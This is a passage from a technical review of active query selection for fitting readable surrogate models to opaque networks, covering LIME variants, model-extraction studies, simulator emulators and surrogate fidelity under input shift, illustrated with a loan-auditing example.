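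| Data and network | Method | Stability | Fidelity ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, TabTransformer | LIME | 1.000 | 0.385 |
| Mushrooms, TabTransformer | LIME | 1.000 | 0.394 |
| Breast cancer, two-layer network | CALIME | 0.357 | 0.911 |
| Breast cancer, TabTransformer | CALIME | 0.284 | 0.879 |

LIME selected the same five columns in every run for the first two networks, but its formula accounted for less than 40% of the variation in their outputs. CALIME's formulas matched the breast cancer networks well but used different columns from run to run. This can happen when columns are closely related, because formulas that use different columns may then make similar predictions. An auditor can accept this variation if they only want to predict the network's outputs, but not if they have to tell an applicant "you were refused because of your debt".

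### Keeping queries near the explained input

BayesLIME's variance does not take account of how far a candidate is from the applicant. It can therefore favour distant perturbations whose answers will count for little in the fit. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, include distance in the rule itself. Their method, UnRAvEL, uses a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that predicts the network's output at any input and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. The next query is the input with the highest

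$$a(x) = -\left\lVert x - x_0 - \frac{\bar\sigma\,\epsilon}{\log n}\right\rVert + \sigma_n(x)$$

Here $x_0$ is the explained input, $\sigma_n(x)$ is the standard deviation after $n$ queries, $\bar\sigma$ is the average spread of the columns in the training data, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The first term favours inputs near $x_0$, with a random shift that shrinks as $n$ grows. The second favours inputs where the model is uncertain.

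The formula adds a distance between inputs to an uncertainty about outputs, so the balance depends on their units. If $\sigma_n$ never exceeds 0.5, the program will never choose a query more than 0.5 from the shifted centre, even if it has barely sampled the rest of the neighbourhood. As the uncertainty falls, the queries move towards $x_0$. Repeating almost the same query to a network adds almost no information, though Saini and Prasad regard this movement as a sign of convergence.

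The network's outputs can affect UnRAvEL's choice of queries, but only indirectly, through the length scales of the Gaussian process. Each column has a length scale, which describes how far the column must change before the output changes much, and the program re-estimates the length scales after each query. If the output turns out to change quickly with debt, the length scale for debt becomes short and uncertainty grows faster in that direction. The inverse length scales can also serve as the explanation, since they show how much each column matters. They don't show whether a column raises or lowers the output, so Saini and Prasad also offer a version that fits a sparse linear formula to the same queries.

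Their main experiment measured stability on five tabular datasets, using support vector machines and tree ensembles as the opaque models. They explained each of ten inputs 50 times, using 100 queries each time, and reported the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the similarity. On the three classification datasets, the distance was between 0.15 and 0.30 for UnRAvEL and between 0.52 and 0.83 for LIME. On the two regression datasets, standard UnRAvEL did about as well as LIME on one and better on the other, while a version restricted to linear functions did best on both. Saini and Prasad also state that UnRAvEL improves local fidelity, but their experiments do not measure how closely the surrogate matches the opaque model.

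Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, correct BayesLIME's rule more simply. They calculate how much a query is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients, which comes to $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + \pi(z)\,z^\top V z)$. Their method, EAGLE, therefore ranks candidates by

$$\pi(z)\,z^\top V z$$

Suppose a distant candidate has $z^\top V z = 0.4$ and a weight of 0.05, while a nearby one has 0.1 and 0.8. BayesLIME selects the distant candidate. EAGLE multiplies each value by its weight, which gives 0.02 and 0.08, and selects the nearby one. The ranking still doesn't depend on the network's outputs, so EAGLE is no better than BayesLIME at finding where the network's function bends.

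EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. D-efficiency compares the determinant of $V$ before and after the queries. EAGLE chooses each query to reduce that determinant as much as possible, so the result mainly confirms that it does what its formula specifies. An auditor could compute D-efficiency without querying the network.

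Choosing queries also took time. For a random forest trained on criminal records, 500 queries and the final explanation took 14.56 seconds with BayesLIME, 8.16 with EAGLE and 0.113 with LIME. At the same rate, LIME could have made about 40,000 random queries in the 8.16 seconds EAGLE took. Those would make the coefficients roughly nine times as precise as 500 random queries do, a gain that far outweighs the queries EAGLE saves unless the network is slow or expensive to query.

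### Sampling near the decision boundary

*US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024) generates perturbations close to both the decision boundary and the explained input, and fits a linear model to them. It filters perturbations by the network's uncertainty and by distance. The uncertainty filter uses the network's class probabilities, so the program has to query a perturbation before this filter can discard it, and the discarded ones also count towards the budget. Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan report that US-LIME has higher fidelity than LIME and three of its variants, without a loss of stability, and that its fidelity does not depend on the kernel width.

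Khadka and colleagues' tests on neural networks show a much smaller benefit. Average fidelity ($R^2$) was 0.516 for US-LIME and 0.502 for LIME, and average stability was 0.880 for US-LIME and 0.878 for LIME. US-LIME had higher fidelity on only eight of the 18 networks. Its higher average fidelity comes entirely from the three networks trained on a car-evaluation dataset. On the other 15, LIME averaged 0.474 and US-LIME 0.448.

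Chugh and colleagues ran all these methods repeatedly on the same 50 inputs to compare their stability. The opaque models were random forests for the first four datasets and neural networks for the two image datasets.

| Method | Reoffending | German credit | Census income | Gamma rays | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
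| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| US-LIME | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.587 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME on the tabular data and slightly more stable on the images. Slack and colleagues had reported an average improvement of 53% over LIME and SHAP, another method for explaining single predictions. UnRAvEL's result is the opposite of the original one, although Prasad co-wrote both papers. The two tests used different opaque models and different budgets, which may account for some of the difference. UnRAvEL's similarity of 0.148 on the digits is no better than chance, because each image had 20 segments and two random sets of five would have an average similarity of 0.155.

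Chugh and colleagues found US-LIME less stable than LIME on all four tabular datasets, whereas Khadka and colleagues found no difference on average. The two studies measured stability differently, one by repeating the run on the same input and the other by altering the input slightly. Chugh and colleagues also found EAGLE more stable than LIME on every dataset, by 0.03 to 0.15. They report no fidelity scores, so this is evidence that EAGLE's explanations are more repeatable, but not that they are more accurate.

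### Changing the region or the form

Other recent methods get larger gains in fidelity by changing where the perturbations come from or what the surrogate looks like. ABLE, Khadka and colleagues' own method, builds pairs of inputs on either side of the network's decision boundary:

1. It draws 150 points very close to the explained input.
2. It alters each point just enough to change the network's label.
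3. It alters the result just enough to change the label back.
4. It fits a logistic regression to the inputs from steps 2 and 3.

Unlike a small tree, a logistic regression can follow a slanted boundary, so it can make good use of these pairs. The best version of ABLE, which finds its pairs with the network's gradients, had an average fidelity ($R^2$) of 0.906, compared with LIME's 0.502. A version that needs only the network's outputs reached 0.831. The best version's stability was only slightly higher than LIME's, at 0.915 compared with 0.878.

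However, Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own perturbations. ABLE's test points lay within 0.2 of the explained input after the columns were rescaled, while LIME's came from LIME's sampling procedure. The figures of 0.906 and 0.502 therefore measure fidelity on different distributions, and it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if both methods were tested on the same one.

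Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compare methods more fairly by testing each one on 50,000 fresh perturbations from the same neighbourhood. Their method, HF-LIME, changes both the region sampled and the form of the surrogate. It samples directly from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant perturbations less weight, which wastes many of them. If LIME perturbs 20 rescaled columns by about one unit each, the squared distance is about 20, and with a kernel width of 1 a typical perturbation has a weight of about two billionths. At LIME's default width, the weight is still only 0.17.

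HF-LIME also replaces the straight line with a regression spline, which is made of straight pieces that join at bends. Another method in the comparison, LEMON, samples in the same way as HF-LIME but keeps the linear surrogate, so the effects of region and form can be separated. The average error in the predicted probability over the five datasets and six kernel widths, for neural networks only, was:

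| Method | Region | Surrogate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Wide, with weights | Linear | 0.36 |
| LEMON | Local | Linear | 0.18 |
| HF-LIME | Local | Spline | 0.15 |

Sampling from the right region halved the error, and changing the surrogate's form reduced it by about another sixth. None of these methods uses earlier answers to choose queries. The result therefore also shows that LIME's usual perturbations are a weak baseline, because an active method could beat them simply by querying closer to the explained input.

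HF-LIME improves fidelity. Shrestha and colleagues also call it more stable, but they measured how much the error varied across explained inputs, not whether repeated runs give the same explanation. A spline is also somewhat harder to read than a single coefficient for each column. In the debt example, it would have one extra term, which is zero up to the applicant's current debt and rises beyond that point. With that term, the surrogate could match the network over the whole range using a handful of random queries, whereas a straight line can't exceed an $R^2$ of 0.8 wherever the auditor queries.

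## Evidence from opaque copies, simulators and human-labelled data

Few experiments isolate the effect of choosing queries when fitting a readable surrogate. Many more isolate it for three related tasks: copying a network into another network, emulating a slow simulator, and training a classifier on labels from people. None of these fully matches the auditor's situation. In copying, a network also supplies the labels, but the copy is usually about as large as the original, so it can match the original far more closely than a tree of depth four can.

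### Copying models of a known form

Most researchers who study copying want to know how cheaply a customer could steal a model that a company sells by the query. Tramèr and colleagues tested three ways to spend the same budget on a service that returns only labels:

- Uniform querying draws inputs evenly from the whole input space.
- Line search bisects towards the original model's decision boundary.
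- Adaptive retraining fits a copy to some uniform queries and then adds queries in rounds along the copy's own boundary, which makes it a form of uncertainty sampling.

Each copy had the same form as the original. For logistic regressions with two classes, adaptive retraining was more efficient than line search or uniform querying. With 827 queries on average, its copies matched the originals on over 99% of test inputs. It also did best for logistic regressions with more classes and for support vector machines with curved boundaries. For neural networks, neither adaptive retraining nor line search gave much benefit over uniform querying.

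A two-class logistic regression has a single flat boundary, so a query near any part of it helps to locate the whole. A network's boundary bends, so locating one stretch of it reveals little about the next. The auditor's surrogate has to imitate a network's boundary, which makes the weak result for networks more relevant. Tramèr and colleagues also expected retraining to work poorly for decision trees, because tree-learning programs choose their splits greedily, but they did not test this.

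They also copied trees using a service that revealed which leaf each input reached. By varying one column at a time until the leaf changed, they recovered every path of a 26-leaf tree for German credit data with 1,722 queries. This method doesn't transfer to neural networks because they have no leaves.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that someone copying a model through a service that accepts any input is in the same position as an active learner that uses query synthesis. Any synthesis algorithm with a proven limit on its number of queries is also a copying method with the same limit. They used 900 queries to copy a linear classifier of handwritten digits, with 64 input columns, to a precision of 0.0001. The limit for random querying grows in proportion to the number of columns divided by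 the error, which gives 640,000 here, ignoring constant factors. The lower bounds for imperfect surrogates imply that such savings require a copy of the right form.

For support vector machines with curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generate random candidates and query the one closest to the current copy's boundary. Each choice takes one query instead of the several a line search needs. They report a 5- to 224-fold improvement over Tramèr and colleagues' approach, which already used active learning, so these figures don't measure the gain over random querying.

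Their rule for trees is a form of importance weighting. For each new applicant, the program compares the current tree with an alternative that changes the answer in that applicant's leaf. It always queries the network if the alternative's estimated error is higher by no more than

$$\mu(n) = \sqrt{\frac{c_0 \ln n}{n-1}} + \frac{c_0 \ln n}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of applicants seen so far. Otherwise, it queries with a lower probability. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that earlier tree experiments used $c_0 = 8$. With that value, the rule would do little for the auditor at first. An average leaf in the auditor's tree holds 1/16 of applicants, so changing its answer raises the error by at most 6.25 percentage points. The limit $\mu(n)$ stays above 6.25 points until the program has seen about 23,000 applicants. Until then, it queries everyone who reaches a leaf of average size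 or smaller, which is close to random querying. A smaller constant would make it selective sooner.

### Building queries by gradient ascent

The most dramatic gain from committee disagreement comes from Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, who tried to recover a network's exact weights. Their committee consists of networks with the same architecture as the original but different random starting weights. The program starts from random inputs and changes them by small gradient steps to increase the committee's disagreement. For members $N_1, \dots, N_p$, it maximises

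$$\frac{1}{p^2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \left\lVert \frac{N_i(x)}{\lVert N_i(x)\rVert_1} - \frac{N_j(x)}{\lVert N_j(x)\rVert_1} \right\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. In an earlier version without the division, the program increased disagreement simply by finding inputs that made all the outputs large.

They tested several ways of querying on a network of about 100,000 weights that recognises digits:

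| Queries | Number | Largest error in any weight | Average error, first and second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 60,000 | 1.06 | 0.035, 0.024 |
| Random, uniform | 550,000 | 3.2 | 0.005, 0.004 |
| Random, normally distributed | 550,000 | 3.4 | 0.004, 0.003 |
| Near inputs the copy gets most wrong | 550,000 | 3.2 | 0.009, 0.005 |
| Committee disagreement | 550,000 | 0.000044 | 0.0000035, 0.0000079 |

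Using the committee to find the inputs that best distinguished the remaining candidates reduced the average error several hundredfold compared with random querying at the same budget. Querying near the copy's largest mistakes, a form of direct comparison, did no better than random querying.

The conditions favoured the committee because Goldfeder and colleagues knew the network's architecture, so a perfect copy was among the candidates, and they received the network's full numerical outputs. They also measured errors in the weights. An auditor only needs a copy precise enough to give the right label on nearly every image, and an average error of 0.004 per weight might already be small enough for that.

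Gradient ascent also suits few readable surrogates. A tree's prediction stays constant within a leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The difference between two linear formulas is also linear, so the search moves to an edge of the permitted range. The same behaviour made BayesLIME's variance rule miss a bend in the middle.

### Querying from the wrong pool

Someone stealing a network often has no data like the data it was trained on. The main finding of *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) is that access to data from the right distribution affects the theft's success more than the rule for choosing queries. A random image is almost never a useful query. Shafran and colleagues estimate that about one random input in 10 million falls within the distribution of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

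They illustrate the problem with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin. If the line continues unchanged outside the region that matters, two queries are enough to find its slope. If the boundary follows a different line on each side of that region, estimating the five numbers that describe it takes at least six queries. The task inside the region is as simple as before, but someone who doesn't know where the region begins and ends has to learn all three lines. Synthesized applicants, such as the 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, can waste queries in the same way.

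Some methods make up for missing data with a very large number of queries. One trains a generator to synthesize images on which the copy and the network disagree, and Shafran and colleagues cite a budget of 20 million queries for it on CIFAR-10. They found that a copier with 3,000 photographs from the right distribution, 5% of the dataset, could extract a model by querying the network on those alone. They conclude that the network then acts as little more than a source of labels. An auditor with a pool of real applications is in the same position and so has less to gain from synthesizing queries.

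Choosing queries can matter a great deal when the pool is unsuitable. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, copied digit classifiers using pictures of handwritten letters. Their method filters the pool in three steps:

1. It selects the inputs for which the current copy's predictions have the highest entropy.
2. It reduces them to a varied subset.
3. From that subset, it queries the inputs most similar to earlier queries on which the copy still differs most from the network.

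The last step is a form of direct comparison that takes little extra work, because it reuses answers the program already has. *AID* trains a classifier for the same purpose, whereas Marich only measures distances.

Karmakar and Basu compared their method, Marich, with random querying and four other active rules at equal budgets, and they usually report only the best of these five rivals. With 1,863 queries to a logistic regression, Marich's copy classified 73.98% of digits correctly, compared with 52.60% for the best rival. With 6,317 queries to a small image network, the figures were 86.83% and 82.51%. They also report that the predicted probabilities of Marich's copies were two to four times closer to the original's than those of the other methods. Random querying is one of the five rivals, so the gains over it are at least as large as the gains over the best rival. These gains may depend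 heavily on the pool. Some letters in it look like digits and others don't, so a rule that finds the useful ones has an advantage it would not have in a pool of digits.

### A committee's vote and its members

*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used committee disagreement to copy image classifiers from labels alone. A committee of five networks with different designs chose queries from 1.2 million general photographs. The paper tested two selection rules, the entropy of the committee's average prediction and the entropy of its votes, with up to 30,000 queries per run. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the original network. The last column uses the better rule for each dataset.

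| Images | Random queries, one network | Entropy sampling, one network | Committee queries, one member | Committee queries, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes of objects | 76.9% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.8% |
| 100 classes of objects | 42.8% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 49.9% |
| 256 classes of objects | 61.2% | 56.3% | 61.9% | 66.1% |
| 200 species of bird | 36.9% | 32.1% | 39.2% | 41.7% |

The vote beat random querying by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The single member with the same design as the original network beat random querying by only 0.8 points on average, and did worse than random querying on the first dataset. Even this comparison favours the committee, because Jindal and colleagues report the highest agreement each member achieved. Most of the vote's advantage therefore came from combining five networks, some of them more capable than the original. On the first dataset,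 the best member reached 87.1%, more than the vote. A vote of five networks fitted to random queries would have been a better control.

For an auditor who has to show a loan officer one tree, the fourth column is more relevant than the fifth. The third column is also discouraging, because entropy sampling with a single network was worse than random querying on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 4.9 points, even though the labels came from a network and contained no noise.

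### Emulating a simulator

Simulators, like networks, can label any valid input and usually return the same output for the same input. Engineers choosing which simulations to run therefore face much the same problem as the auditor. The main difference is that a simulation may take seconds or hours, so each query avoided saves far more computing time than it would with a small network. Another difference is that most emulators are neural networks, which can keep improving with more data long after a small tree has reached its limit.

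Zanisi, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient training sets for surrogate models of tokamak turbulence*, emulated a simulator of the hot plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. It takes 15 inputs, and they studied five outputs that describe how turbulence carries heat, particles and momentum. In more than 75% of the available simulations, the relevant kind of turbulence never develops and the outputs are zero. Their method starts with 20,000 random simulations and then repeats three steps:

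1. One group of networks predicts which candidates will produce turbulence and discards the rest.
2. For each output, a committee of five networks predicts its value for the remaining candidates.
3. The program runs the simulations for which the committees' variance, added over all five outputs, is largest.

Active querying needed between one half and one twentieth as many simulations as random querying to reach the same accuracy. Both methods used the same networks and training settings, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of the two.

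Part of the saving comes from avoiding the region without turbulence. About 80% of the actively chosen simulations produced turbulence, compared with 25% of the random ones, so each query was 3.2 times as likely to be useful for predicting the outputs. An auditor interested only in refusals could get a similar benefit by sampling at random from the applicants that a rough surrogate predicts the network will refuse. The rest of the saving must come from using the committee's variance to choose queries.

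The same emulators matched or exceeded most of the scores of earlier emulators that used 100 times as many simulations. That larger ratio also reflects changes to the networks and the separation of the two prediction tasks, so it does not isolate the benefit of choosing queries.

In a variant of the experiment, the program chose simulations using only the variance of one output. Its predictions of that output improved greatly, but the networks that predict whether turbulence will develop, which learned from the same simulations, did worse than with random querying. The selection rule did not measure how useful a simulation would be to those networks. Zanisi and colleagues suggest that with all five outputs, the combined uncertainties happened to select simulations that were also informative about where turbulence begins.

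The emulator's design also matters. In *Feasibility Study on Active Learning of Smart Surrogates for Scientific Simulations*, Bajracharya, Toledo-Marín and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of image-processing network to emulate how a substance spreads from two sources. Choosing simulations by uncertainty showed promise, especially when the program estimated the emulator's error on each candidate, but an appropriate network design was critical. If the result varies between two large networks, an auditor can't assume it will carry over to a tree.

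### Lower squared error, higher absolute error

Nugraha, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design*, studied the rubber seal along a car's window frame. Their model fills in a design's missing measurements and predicts the seal's force. In the hardest version of the task, up to six of the 12 measurements are missing.

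The program measures uncertainty by making 20 predictions for each design with different parts of the network randomly switched off. From every 3,000 candidates, it labels the 750 with the most variable predictions and another 250 at random. The errors in the hardest task, on a scale where the force has a standard deviation of about 1, were:

| Querying | Labels | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
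|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20,000 | 0.042 | 0.080 |
| Active | 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| Random | 60,000 | 0.0260 | 0.0503 |
| Active | 76,000 | 0.0164 | 0.0628 |

At 20,000 labels, active querying reduced both squared and absolute error. In the second pair of models, the actively trained one had 16,000 more labels than the one trained on random queries. Its squared error was 37% lower, but its absolute error was 25% higher.

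The active model can have a higher mean absolute error but a lower mean squared error because squaring gives large errors much more weight. For example, suppose that out of 100 designs, the random model makes an error of 0.02 on 96 and 0.8 on the other four. Its mean absolute error is 0.051 and its mean squared error is 0.026. If the active model makes an error of 0.04 on the same 96 designs and 0.6 on the other four, its mean absolute error rises to 0.062, but its mean squared error falls to 0.016. Active querying has then doubled the error on 96% of designs and reduced the largest errors by a quarter. These errors are invented, but they reproduce the reported averages almost exactly.

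Uncertainty sampling could plausibly have this effect, since it uses most of the budget on inputs with highly variable predictions, where large errors are more likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on the surrogate's purpose. An auditor who wants to avoid badly misjudging anyone's default probability might prefer the active model. But if the auditor counts a prediction within 0.03 of the network's as a match, the random model matches on 96 designs and the active model on none.

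Nugraha and colleagues also trained the two models differently. They trained each random model once for 100 passes through its data, but updated the active model for ten passes after every batch. This could have affected the balance between small and large errors regardless of how the program chose the labels. The 76,000-label model was also the best of three checkpoints they compared from a run of 100 rounds. Its $R^2$ was 0.984, compared with 0.970 at both 20,000 and 102,000 labels. A model chosen at its peak will look better than it would on average, although the random model was also the best of ten.

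The reported savings in labels also need careful reading. Active querying reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 with 14,000 labels, compared with 20,000 for random querying. However, Nugraha and colleagues tested random samples only in steps of 10,000, so random querying might have reached that level anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000. The saving is clearer at an $R^2$ of 0.97, which took 20,000 active labels and between 30,000 and 40,000 random ones. Simulating the original 885,735 designs took about three weeks, or two seconds each. Using 10,000 to 20,000 fewer labels would therefore save roughly six to 11 hours of simulation, but less than a second with the lender's network.

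### Committees of formulas

Symbolic regression is closer to the auditor's task because its result is readable. It searches for a formula that fits the data, often by evolving a population of candidates, and the best of these can serve as a committee without extra fitting.

In *Active Learning Improves Performance on Symbolic Regression Tasks in StackGP* (2022), Nathan Haut, Wolfgang Banzhaf and Bill Punch describe a program that searches for formulas that fit a few data points, adds a point where the formulas' predictions are most uncertain, and searches again. It rediscovered 72 of 100 equations from physics, but that count doesn't measure the gain over the same number of random queries.

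A single query can be so effective here because formulas that agree at some inputs can differ widely at others. Suppose debt $d$ is in thousands, and two candidate formulas for the probability of default are $0.02d$ and $0.002d^2$. Both predict 0 at no debt and 0.20 at a debt of 10,000, so queries at those two points can't distinguish them. At 5,000 they predict 0.10 and 0.05, and at 20,000 they predict 0.40 and 0.80. The committee queries 20,000, where the predictions differ most, and the answer shows which formula is right, if either is.

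Physics equations meet that condition because some short formula is exactly right. A network trained on loan applications almost certainly does not follow a short formula. If it returns 0.55 at 20,000, both formulas are wrong, and the search may choose a compromise that fits that unusual applicant but fits applicants with ordinary debts less well. Formulas with powers or exponentials also tend to diverge at extreme values, so an auditor would have to keep the queries within a realistic range.

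### Benchmarks with human labels

Research on human-labelled data includes many more comparisons with random querying, often on tabular data with a fixed pool of real inputs. But it measures accuracy rather than fidelity, human labels contain errors, and query budgets are usually much smaller than an auditor's.

In *Is Margin All You Need?* (2022), Dara Bahri and colleagues compared querying rules on 69 tabular datasets. Margin sampling matched or outperformed the other rules, including much newer ones, in a wide range of settings. This suggests that an auditor should try a simple rule before building a complicated one, although they fitted neural networks, so the result doesn't show that margin sampling suits a small tree.

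Active methods may help on average without helping reliably. Abhishek Ghose, who also developed the oracle method for training small models, and Emma Nguyen tested how often they beat random sampling in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (2024). The results depended on the combination of dataset, numerical representation of the text, classifier and number of labels, so a gain in one published setting is weak evidence about another. A user with human labellers can rarely afford to check whether active methods help in their own setting, but an auditor can compare them with random sampling on the lender's network in an afternoon.

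Decision trees add their own instability. In *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* (2007), Kenneth Dwyer and Robert Holte measured the accuracy of trees built with C4.5, a standard tree program, and how much their structure changed during querying. Query-by-bagging produced the most stable and accurate trees of the existing methods they compared. Changing the formula that C4.5 uses to choose its splits further improved both stability and accuracy. This evidence is among the most relevant from human-labelled data because the final model was a single readable tree and the committee that chose the queries also consisted of trees.

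### Choosing with one model and showing another

The model that chooses the queries is often different from the one people see. An auditor might choose queries with a committee or, like Zhou and colleagues, with a support vector machine, and then fit a decision tree to the answers.

In *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning* (1994), David Lewis and Jason Catlett used a fast probabilistic classifier to choose training examples for C4.5. The resulting classifiers had lower error rates than those fitted to random samples ten times as large. The task was to recognise news headlines on uncommon topics, where almost any reasonable classifier can improve on random sampling by finding more examples of the rare class.

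Later results were less consistent. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019), David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace found that, on language tasks, data selected by one model did not consistently train a different model better than random data did. Similarly, in the tokamak experiment, which used noiseless labels, simulations chosen for one prediction task made another model worse than random querying would have.

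The cost of reuse is easy to estimate when the auditor knows how the queries were distributed. Suppose a linear formula chooses 5,000 queries and places half of them among 5% of applicants, where its own predictions are uncertain. The auditor then fits a tree that has no special difficulty with that group. The correction is the same as for an over-queried leaf, with weights of 0.1 inside the group and 1.9 outside it. For weighted answers, the equivalent number of random queries is roughly

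$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{5{,}000^2}{2{,}500 \times 0.1^2 + 2{,}500 \times 1.9^2} \approx 2{,}760$$

For this tree, the 5,000 chosen queries are therefore about as useful as 2,760 random ones. If the tree has the same difficulty with the group as the formula does, the extra answers may be worth collecting.

An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing queries with a committee of trees of the same depth as the final tree, since the committee and the final tree are likely to be uncertain about the same inputs. An auditor who expects to fit several kinds of surrogate to the same answers has a stronger reason to query at random, or at least to record each query's probability of selection so that the answers can be weighted when fitting any later model.

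## Fidelity when the inputs change

Suppose the auditor fits a tree to this year's applicants, and next year the lender starts advertising to students. The network stays the same, but the loan officers who rely on the tree now see different applicants. Queries that made little difference to fidelity on the old applicants might make much more difference on the new ones, or they might have distorted the tree without improving fidelity on either group.

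### Testing a surrogate on shifted inputs

Write $D$ for the distribution of the original applicants and $D'$ for the later one. A test of fidelity under shift has four steps:

1. Name $D'$ before fitting anything, for example "applicants under 25" or "applications from the new branches".
2. Fit the surrogate $g$ to queries chosen without any inputs from $D'$.
3. Draw inputs from $D'$, send them to the same network and measure $\text{Fid}_{D'}(g)$.
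4. Fit another surrogate $g'$, of the same form and size, to many queries from $D'$, and measure its fidelity on fresh inputs from $D'$.

The fidelity test doesn't require true outcomes, so the auditor can run it on the day the new applications arrive. An accuracy test has to wait until the borrowers repay or default. If the lender retrains the network before the fidelity test, the auditor is comparing the tree with a network it wasn't fitted to, and a fall in fidelity no longer shows how well the queries prepared the tree for new inputs.

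Step 4 helps to explain any fall:

$$\text{Fid}_D(g) - \text{Fid}_{D'}(g) = \big[\text{Fid}_D(g) - \text{Fid}_{D'}(g')\big] + \big[\text{Fid}_{D'}(g') - \text{Fid}_{D'}(g)\big]$$

Suppose the tree's fidelity falls from 91% to 80% on the new applicants, and a tree fitted to them reaches 84%. Seven of the 11 points are lost because the network is harder for a small tree to imitate there. Better queries could have recovered only about four.

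An overall fidelity figure can also hide where the surrogate fails. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines fidelity on a named set of uses and recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. If the surrogate is a tree, the auditor can report fidelity for each leaf.

Numerical outputs need extra care because $R^2$ depends on how much the network's output varies. A mean squared error of 0.05 gives an $R^2$ of 0.90 if the variance is 0.5, but only 0.50 if the variance is 0.1. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network being more nonlinear there. A narrower spread of predicted prices could also have contributed.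 Eshbaugh does not say whether the surrogate was refitted in each range.

The surrogate's error against the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower in the top tenth. A shift in the inputs can therefore reverse which model is more accurate without changing fidelity.

### New proportions, new combinations and impossible inputs

In the mildest kind of shift, only the proportions of familiar kinds of applicants change. Suppose 80% of applicants reach leaves where the tree's fidelity is 98%, and 20% reach leaves where it is 70%. Overall fidelity is 92.4%. If new applicants are split equally between the two groups of leaves, overall fidelity falls to 84%. The auditor can calculate the new figure without querying the network again, as long as the applicants within each leaf are much the same as before.

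*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) tests a similar condition when a model's average prediction changes. It separates changes in how many inputs reach each leaf of a tree from changes in the model's average output within a leaf. In one example, a forest of 100 trees predicted cancer 25.3 percentage points less often in later cases. Changes in how many cases reached each leaf explained all but 0.4% of this drop for one tree from the forest, but left 31.2% unexplained for another. For neural networks, *ShapShift* grows a surrogate tree specifically to make the unexplained part small. Two trees with equal fidelity on $D$ may therefore differ in how well their leaves explain a later shift.

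New combinations of familiar values are harder to handle. Suppose every applicant over 30 in the pool has held the same job for more than five years, and no other applicant has. The network approves people with more than five years in the job, and the tree approves people over 30, so fidelity is 100%. Then the lender attracts career changers, and age and years in the job become unrelated. If half the new applicants are over 30 and half have more than five years in the job, fidelity falls to 50%. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses an abstract version of this case to show why perfect fidelity on one distribution can mislead.

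No rule for picking queries from the original pool would help, because both models give the same answer for everyone in it. One synthesized applicant, aged 45 with one year in the job, would expose the difference. A committee containing an age-based tree and a job-based tree would disagree on that applicant, so committee-guided synthesis could find the query at once. But random querying would also find such an applicant quickly if the auditor drew the two columns independently. Half of those draws would separate the trees, so five draws would include at least one that did with a probability of 97%. Committee-guided synthesis would save more queries if only a rare combination of several columns separated the candidate trees.

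Comparing explanations can reveal the same ambiguity earlier. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) compare which inputs matter in several emulators of a simulator and use the differences to guide further sampling. If one of the auditor's trees relies on age and another on years in the job, the auditor knows to vary those two columns separately.

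Some inputs, such as the 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, will never occur. Any realistic $D'$ gives them zero probability, so matching the network on them cannot raise fidelity under $D'$.

### What chosen queries could gain or lose

Active querying could help when a rare group becomes common. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of applicants. About 25 of 5,000 random queries would come from the group, while a committee whose models disagree about the group might select 500. If the additional answers raise fidelity within the group from 60% to 90%, that improvement adds 0.15 of a percentage point to overall fidelity on the original applicants. If the group grows to 20% of applicants, the same improvement adds six points.

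The querying rule cannot identify in advance which rare group will grow, though, and a tree of depth four has few leaves for small groups. The auditor may gain more by storing the answers and refitting the tree with new weights once the shift is known. Those 500 answers are then available even if the original tree did not separate the group from the rest of the data.

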